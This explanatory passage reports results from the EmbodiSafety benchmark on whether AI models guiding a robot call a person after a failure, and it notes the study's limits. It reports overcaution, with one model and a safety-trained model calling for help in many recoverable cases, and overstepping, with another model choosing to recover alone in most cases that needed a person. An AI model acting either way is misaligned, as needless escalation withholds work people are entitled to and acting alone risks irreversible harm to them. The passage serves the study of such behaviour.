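The robot can also ask a person for help. *EmbodiSafety* (Cui, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models do so when they should. In one part of the benchmark, a model receives two to eight images of a robot's progress and chooses among six responses, including recovering alone and calling a person. Recovering alone is correct only if the failure has caused no irreversible harm and the robot has a workable remedy.

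Claude Opus 5.5 called a person in about 91 per cent of the cases that required one, but also in 22 per cent of the cases where the robot could have recovered alone. If one failure in ten needed a person, about two-thirds of Claude's calls after a failure would be unnecessary. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, an open model, made the more dangerous mistake of choosing to recover alone in 85 per cent of the cases that required a person.

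Safety training can make a model call for help too often. Cui and colleagues trained a model with 4 billion parameters on 40,000 safety examples. After training, it no longer tried to recover alone in cases that needed a person, but it called for help in 56 per cent of the cases it could have handled, up from 7 per cent.

These are separate decisions about AI-generated images, and no robot acted on them. Cui and colleagues also rejected any image in which an important object was hidden. An image of soup with a spoon under the surface would have been excluded, so the results don't show whether a model would check for one.
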